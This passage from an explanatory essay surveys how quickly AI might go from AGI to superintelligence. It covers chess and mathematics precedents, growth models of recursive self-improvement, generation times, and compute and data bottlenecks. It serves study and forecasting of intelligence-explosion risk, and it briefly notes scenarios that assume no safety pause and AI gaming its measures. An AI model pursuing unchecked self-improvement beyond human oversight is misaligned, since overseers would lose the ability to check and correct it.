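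Another explanation is that people use their brain's powerful hardware very badly on tasks it didn't evolve for, as Moravec's paradox suggests. Alexander compares a weak chess player to a girl whose $5,000 gaming computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a block-building game. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of blocks in the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Perhaps most people play chess like this, while masters have learned to use their fast visual system to see patterns on the board. Human play would then range from almost as bad as possible to very good, and a machine would take a long time to cross that range.

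The machines also used poor methods. Another of Alexander's commenters notes that early chess programs looked at every possible sequence of moves. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much computation, and exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress. Grace estimates that chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. She compares this with doubling the size of a human brain, an increase of about seven standard deviations. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about a third, so intelligence would rise by about two standard deviations, which might be worth 300 points at chess. At 50 points per doubling, a gain of 2,000 points takes 40 doublings, and at 300 it takes about seven. If AI improves with size as people seem to, it could cross the human range much faster than chess programs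 did. Grace warns that each step of this estimate is shaky, especially the assumption that the trend would continue to a brain twice the normal size.

Alexander uses driving to test the idea that the human range is wide because the tasks are unnatural. Brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them, so the range for driving ought to be narrow. Yet in 2017 it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. They have improved a lot since. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The human figure includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo chooses where its cars operate,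 so it is hard to say whether they have passed the best drivers. This progress took years, partly because the cars had to handle events that a car meets only once in millions of miles.

Self-driving cars also show the effect of uneven skills. They reacted faster than any person long before they could cope with ice or an animal running into the road, so their overall record fell somewhere in the human range. Chess programs were similarly uneven after 1997, when people could still find strategies that exploited their weaknesses. Alexander accepts this but is surprised that the average of superhuman and subhuman skills falls in the human range so often. One of his commenters convincingly answers that people hold contests with machines only where both sides have a chance, and so not, for example, between accountants and spreadsheets.

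The remaining possibility is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is wide. On an invented scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, an AI that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years and Einstein 45 years later. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence for a wide range of performance. In a 1957 study, the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Alexander worries that if evolution took human ancestors so far beyond chimpanzees in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is easy to make bigger once it has been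 invented. AI might then cross the human range slowly and still go far past it.

These explanations are compatible, and most of them probably applied to chess. Only a wide range of underlying intelligence would give much reason to expect a general AI to move slowly through the human range. Better training methods can improve both practice and algorithms.

### Mathematics since 2023

Language models went from weak to outstanding at mathematics in about three years. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition. Specialised systems were ahead of them, and by the summer of 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Wang,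 in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, was surprised by how soon this happened but not that it happened, since medallists train for many hours on past problems and machines could do the same.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The developers of the proof checker Lean list Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, among them.

AI then moved on to unsolved problems. Early in 2026 it settled several minor conjectures, some of which people may never have seriously attempted. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the later results. In May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Paul Erdős's fairly famous question of how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706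 significant results at once.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that at least one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

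*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts at the proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do without expert guidance than the Riemann proof, which better shows how much AI can help an expert.

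How long machines took to go from weak to outstanding at proving theorems depends on which programs one counts. Language models took about three years. But AI Impacts measures progress in chess from the first program of any kind that could play like a beginner. By the same rule, progress in proof took about 70 years, starting in 1956, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved dozens of theorems from a logic textbook. Most of the improvement came in the last three years, and a forecast extrapolated from the first 67 would have been badly wrong about them.

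AI may not yet have crossed the whole range of human performance in mathematics. In August 2026 the philosopher Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, pointed out that machines had already taken over numerical calculation, which used to fill about half of an eminent mathematician's working life, and much of the routine manipulation of formulas. Proof is next, and he thinks two deeper activities lie beyond it, choosing good questions and founding new fields such as probability theory. There are more possible statements one journal line long than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need a way to tell which ones were worth trying. As for new fields, Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody had those ideas for another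 two thousand years.

Ord wrote this before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions", which suggests that this ability matters less than Ord thinks. This is some evidence against Ord, but people had chosen the problem and knew it was important. The Riemann proof might turn out to be stronger evidence. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. According to Torres, one number theorist says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like new connections. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so it may be a while before anyone knows. Ord says only that there is little evidence either way about AI's ability to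 ask good questions, and that AI may learn to do it very quickly.

### What follows for a general system

Grace concluded in 2015 that general AI would probably take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If a general system consists of skills that cross the human range gradually and at different times, it won't cross that range faster than the individual skills do. Her point still holds for the slowest skills, which determine when an AI counts as AGI. It holds less well for the rest, because language models have improved at mathematics, programming and translation together, and developers didn't have to spend forty years on each.

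How long older fields took is also a poor guide to today's pace. If the computing power available to chess programmers doubled every two years, it would have grown about 24-million-fold over 49 years. Effective compute now grows roughly tenfold a year, so the same increase would take a little over seven years. The comparison is crude because effective compute includes better algorithms and the chess figure doesn't, but it makes it much less surprising that machines have recently passed from weak to best human performance in less time.

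The fields with good records are not a fair sample of cognitive work, and they can make crossings look either slower or faster than they typically are. Tasks that machines mastered almost at once, such as arithmetic, hardly appear in the table because nobody plotted their progress, and leaving them out makes crossings look slower. On the other hand, it is easy to tell who won a game of Go or whether a proof is valid, so an AI can practise millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can score a business strategy or a peace negotiation that way, and the results may take years to arrive. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, says that substantial generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count against his view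 that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress.

The record therefore gives little reason to expect a general AI to pass from weak to best human performance in days, and no reason to think it must take decades. Three years is realistic for a field where a computer can check the answers, but the time for other fields is unknown. AI Impacts notes, however, that people did the research that improved the machines in nearly all of these cases, and that the times could be much shorter if AI did it instead.

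## How AI that does AI research could shorten the interval

An AGI could take over the research that improves AI. It could speed up that research even if it were no smarter than its designers, because a company that can't hire a million good researchers might be able to run a million copies of the AGI.

### Once round the loop

Training a leading model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained the first AGI could then run a very large number of copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the computing power needed to train a frontier model at the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years.

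Suppose a company with 1,000 human researchers runs 100,000 copies of an AGI, each as productive as one of them. Its research labour has grown about a hundredfold. The copies look for better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run the model, and eventually they halve the computation that each copy needs. The same chips can now run 200,000 copies, which start work on the next improvement. The company could also use the freed computation to make each copy think faster, or to train a more capable AI. If progress keeps accelerating without new chips, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms work on existing hardware straight away, so the company doesn't have to wait years for a new chip factory.

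The first AGI might need a lot of computing power to run, though. Many models do better when they think for longer, and Eth and Davidson consider an AI that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Research labour would rise as the company made the AI more efficient, rather than jump on the day AGI arrived.

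That rise could still be quick. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. If AI did 1% as much useful research as people do, and its output grew tenfold a year, it would match human output after two years and produce ten times as much after three.

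Feedback loops are common in technology and don't always cause explosive growth. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. A loop accelerates progress only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, but improvements tend to get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of AGIs keeps doubling. But if the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice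 as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in 1995 that puts this more precisely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how forecasters have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power supplies. Jones's equation is

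dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which A grows, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers' percentage improvement per year falls by about 30%. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage improvement per year would therefore keep falling, and a company would have to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

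Once AI does all the research, the supply of researchers depends on A as well. If the company devotes computing power C to running them, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays the same, then δ × C^λ is a constant, which we can call k:

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. Successive doublings therefore get faster if p is above 1 and slower if p is below 1. If p is 1, they all take equally long, and efficiency grows exponentially.

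Davidson and his co-authors usually express the same condition with the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If λ is greater than β, then r and p are both above 1. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.4 and p is 1.2. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his r is a different number.)

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after AGI takes six months. Ten doublings would make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, and the table shows how long that would take.

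| p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 21 months | 121 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and p matters much more if the number is large. Five doublings would take 23 months at p = 1.2 and 40 months at p = 0.8. Twenty would take about 43 months at p = 1.2 but 50 years at p = 0.8.

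The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If AGI added enough research labour to cut the first doubling from six months to one, every figure in the table would fall to a sixth of its value. Ten doublings at p = 0.8 would then take about 20 months, compared with 35 months at p = 1.2 with a six-month first doubling. Progress that slows down can therefore reach superintelligence sooner than progress that accelerates, if it starts fast enough.

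Ord points out that an equation for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not really one in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors cleverer. But even unlimited labour of today's kind might not amount to superintelligence. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks whose results a computer can't check.

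### How strong is the loop?

Before AI takes over the research, forecasters can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research group. In image recognition, the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It estimates r at 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

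Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was an r between 1 and 4, since better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, because researchers would no longer get more of it for experiments. In their examples, the first doubling takes a month and researchers don't duplicate work. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

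In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) take the estimate for image recognition and adjust it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
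| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is very sensitive to these steps. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. If it had multiplied r by 1.5 instead, the final figure would have been about 0.9, which implies that progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

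Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally good AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but progress would not be 900 times as fast, since the AIs would duplicate work and share the same computing power for experiments. With typical values for these effects, the 30 copies multiply the pace by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. They settle on a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have found some of the easy improvements.

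They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. By their figures, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. So if superintelligence needed a thousand times the effective compute of an AI that could automate AI research, it would probably follow within a year. They assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. They also assume that the company gets no more chips, which may understate the speed.

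The initial jump in pace accounts for much of this result. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided about half of recent AI progress, so making software progress eight times as fast would give four years of ordinary progress in a year, even if the pace never rose again. With their median values for r and the other quantities, each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the one before, and that small acceleration would fade as software approached its limits. They put these limits 6 to 16 tenfold improvements beyond the first AI that can automate AI research, but admit that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

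A more recent estimate is close to the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the usual equation for treating a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a good one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, researchers wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

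Tadepalli estimates that the computation AI needs to do the same task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The logarithm of the first factor divided by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

The figure for capability comes from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. Tadepalli's central estimate for the equivalent of r is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends on long tasks being hard for AI mainly because they are long. A short task that requires unusual judgement might remain a bottleneck.

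Both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this percentage isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The growth rate of efficiency is by far the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

None of this establishes whether r is above or below 1. But if the central estimates of 1.07 and 1.2 are right, r is close enough to 1 that progress would continue for some time at roughly the pace it reached when AI took over the research. The size of that first jump in pace would then matter to a forecast at least as much as whether progress later accelerates.

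### Generation time

When p is above 1, the growth equation leads to a singularity, a point at which the growing quantity becomes infinite. At p = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects this to happen to AI, since something would stop the growth first. He also shows that a singularity is harder to reach than the equation suggests.

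The equation describes smooth growth, but AI improves in steps. Researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, so a singularity would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time. That is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

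The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years the speed would be infinite.

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even a small fixed improvement in each generation meets the second condition. But generation times can keep falling without meeting the first. If successive generations took 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would eventually exceed any number of years, and there would be no singularity however large the improvements were.

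Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but the gains are limited unless the model itself changes. Designing a better main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson note that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They agree that practical limits would eventually stop this.

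A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity, but it would matter much less for the arrival of superintelligence, which presumably needs only a finite amount of progress. Suppose each round of improvement doubles efficiency and the first takes six months. If each round took half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take almost exactly 12 months. If no round could take less than one month, the rounds would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then one month each, so ten doublings would take 17.5 months, less than half a year longer. After that, efficiency would still grow about 4,000-fold a year.

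A fixed generation time doesn't rule out accelerating growth. If each round took three months, and four successive rounds multiplied AI's efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the total improvement over the year would be about 33,000-fold. Nobody has shown that such improvements are possible.

Ord expects a less extreme pattern, in which AI help gradually shortens the generation time and progress accelerates. Once the generation time could fall no further, progress would become a fast but steady exponential, and it would eventually level off as AI approached some limit. He stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will become unimaginably powerful within hours, but it gives little reason to expect the interval to last decades.

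*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast feedback can amplify progress. It adds that the feedback loop can be strong enough across an industry even when it is too weak inside any one company, because companies learn from one another's improvements. An estimate of r for a single developer could therefore miss some of the feedback.

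### Partial automation before AGI

Most of these calculations start when AI can do all of the research, but AI will have done part of it for years by then. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this makes a sudden takeoff unlikely. An AI slightly worse than an AGI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect on the world, so someone will build it first. It will already be improving AI before AGI arrives, only more slowly.

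*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Simple arithmetic supports part of his argument. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do its share of the work almost instantly. The project takes 50 days when AI can do half of the work, 10 days when it can do 90%, and one day when it can do 99%. Research would be ten times as fast before AI could do everything, but gradual automation could still produce a steep rise in speed as AI took over the last few tasks.

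Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but his view may still imply a short interval between AGI and superintelligence, because the slow part comes mostly before AGI. If partial automation had already tripled the pace of progress by the time AGI arrived, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take one year instead of three. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model of Davidson's in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by their economic value) to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

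So far, events fit Christiano's argument better for AI research than for the economy. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that the loop has started before AGI. But world output is growing much more slowly than 19% a year, and it might not reach that rate before AGI if companies first use AI mainly to improve AI.

### A sudden jump from a new kind of AI

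Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much more sudden change that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, he argues that the brain's abilities come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and a small genome has to specify the whole design. With that one design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets without evolution having to adapt the brain to each task. Byrnes thinks that language models lack this algorithm and will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them.

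Once researchers find it, he expects them to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, compared with millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario. He thinks this would take at most about two years and might happen within a single training run. Because he counts from the first impressive results, which come before AGI, the interval from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter still. He also guesses that training such an AI to human level would need only about one gaming graphics card, so many groups could do it.

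His main reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models first become capable by imitating human writing, and it is unclear how they could go much further once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Reaching human level that way is hard, but the same learning process should then take the AI further. Developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make many copies that share what they learn.

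Christiano would naturally reply that developers would use these advantages before AGI to make up for weaknesses. For example, a machine that learned less well than a person might compensate by running a hundred times as fast. Byrnes answers that takeoff would be gradual only if some ingredient improved slowly and was good enough for impressive results but not for superintelligence, and he can't think of such an ingredient.

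This shifts the burden of proof too easily. New technologies often have weaknesses that nobody could have named beforehand, and engineers spend years removing them. The obvious precedent is the long series of improvements to language models. Byrnes responds in a July 2026 note that people exaggerate how much these improvements add up to, and that the real gains depend on language models' heavy use of data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. But he presents his figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess, and it is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

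The comparison between apes and humans gives him some support, because a modest change to the brain preceded an enormous change in what our ancestors could do. Christiano considers this a weak analogy because evolution was not selecting for scientific ability, and so never produced the useful intermediate versions that AI companies would build and sell.

Byrnes's view of language models has become less plausible since 2025. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines or programming libraries, but they have since proved major theorems and sped up AI research. They still can't found and run a large company without human help, which is his own test. They might also discover the brain-like algorithm, and the loop could then lead to the jump he describes. Byrnes doubts they will, but adds that it would hardly change what happened afterwards. Measurements of r can't rule out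 such a jump, because they come from the kinds of AI that already exist.

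## What could keep the interval long

An AI that does AI research still needs chips for its experiments, months to train each new model, and data about the world. If it can't get chips and data faster or shorten training, progress may stay slow however many AI researchers a company runs. Some of these obstacles would only delay superintelligence, while others might prevent it.

### Tasks that resist automation

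Suppose AI does 90% of the work in AI research 100 times as fast as people, and the other 10% goes no faster than before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 0.9 days for the automated work and 10 days for the rest. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that share goes. Here the whole project goes about 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI a million times as fast as people instead of 100 would only raise this to 10. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the same point about algorithms, which can run no faster than their slowest component allows.

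But a ninefold speed-up would still make the interval between AGI and superintelligence very short. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year. If they improved 9.2 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about seven months instead of 2.9 years. If AI could speed up only half of the research, the same increase would take about two years. So this obstacle matters a lot only if there is a large share of the research that AI can't speed up.

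An AGI can, by definition, do virtually all the cognitive work itself, so the remaining delays would mostly come from waiting for experiments, training runs, new chips or someone's approval. A lack of research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments), often given as a reason AI can't yet replace human researchers, would mostly delay AGI rather than lengthen the interval after it.

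AI may also improve some parts of an AI system much more than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to cause "growth spurts" that end when the less improved parts start to limit progress. For example, suppose that two processes each take half of the computation needed to train a model. If AI reduces one to almost nothing, training takes about half as much computation, and the total then stops falling until someone improves the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where results are cheap to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which need expensive tests.

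### Scarce chips for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea in AI by training models with and without it, which requires chips. A company with a million automated researchers and no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The objection's strength depends on how far better thinking can make up for limited computing power. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones.

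Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A common formula for research effort F, if computing power K and labour L start out equally important, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens if labour grows while computing power stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
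|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to what extra researchers can achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

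They estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that computation can easily replace labour, and presumably the reverse. Their estimate of 2.58 means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computation, companies use about 28% more computation per employee.

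But researchers may learn little from an experiment unless the test model is nearly as large as the best current models. Those models have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu count these large experiments instead of raw computation, they estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

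We can't tell from these data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

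Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, but AI might be better than people at extrapolating, which would loosen the limit. The limit in the table also depends on how scarce researchers are to begin with. With σ at 0.5, if computing power had a weight of a tenth in the formula instead of a half, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by ten instead of two.

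If scarce chips prevented any acceleration but progress continued at today's pace, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take only about three years. A much longer interval would require the supply of computing power to grow more slowly too, which could easily happen because electricity, capital or the size of the economy might limit it. If computing power stopped growing entirely and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same increase would take 6.3 years. It would probably take longer, because algorithmic progress has so far depended on ever larger amounts of computation.

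### Training and testing each new model

Ord argues against a singularity by pointing out that each generation of AI would take some minimum time to develop. That minimum also limits how short the interval between AGI and superintelligence could be. If superintelligence were five generations beyond AGI, and each took at least three months to train and test, the interval would be at least 15 months. But nobody knows how many generations it would take, and one might be enough.

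Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, as Forethought notes, but testing may be harder to shorten. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a paper on how to make AI's self-improvement reliable, warns that checking each improvement may take more and more resources. Someone can grade an answer to a mathematics problem in minutes, but it could take months to find out whether an AI is good at running a company.

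### Data and feedback outside checkable fields

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check its answers. In the essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automating R&D is not enough for superintelligence, because nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of those problems. He thinks the only such source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time", meaning one attempt after another. If he is right, AI would have to work in hospitals, courts and factories for a long time before it could surpass people at everything they do there.

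Cunningham and colleagues model a similar possibility. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, and probably at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities improved slowly for lack of data. It would not become a superintelligence until those other abilities caught up.

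The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers objections of this kind in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A reader, Jim, had told him that AI did nothing so impressive in Jim's own job. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and lacks basic abilities to learn, but he thinks that progress in AI research makes AI better at everything else. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. Even so, it is much better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models.

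Cindy Wu, another critic, objects that AI can only improve at something once people have found a way to measure it that the AI can't game. She considers finding such measures most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good general measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods developed for one task often work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

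Patel also tested whether better data depends on experts outside AI. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. This work requires only knowledge of machine learning, so an AI that had mastered machine learning could presumably do it too.

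This is a good answer for pre-training, but later stages of training rely more on outside experts. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that sells simulated work tasks to AI developers. To teach a model about cross-border acquisitions, for instance, a firm hires someone who works on them professionally to put together the documents, spreadsheets and grading rules. AI agents can already speed up parts of this process, including interviews with the experts.

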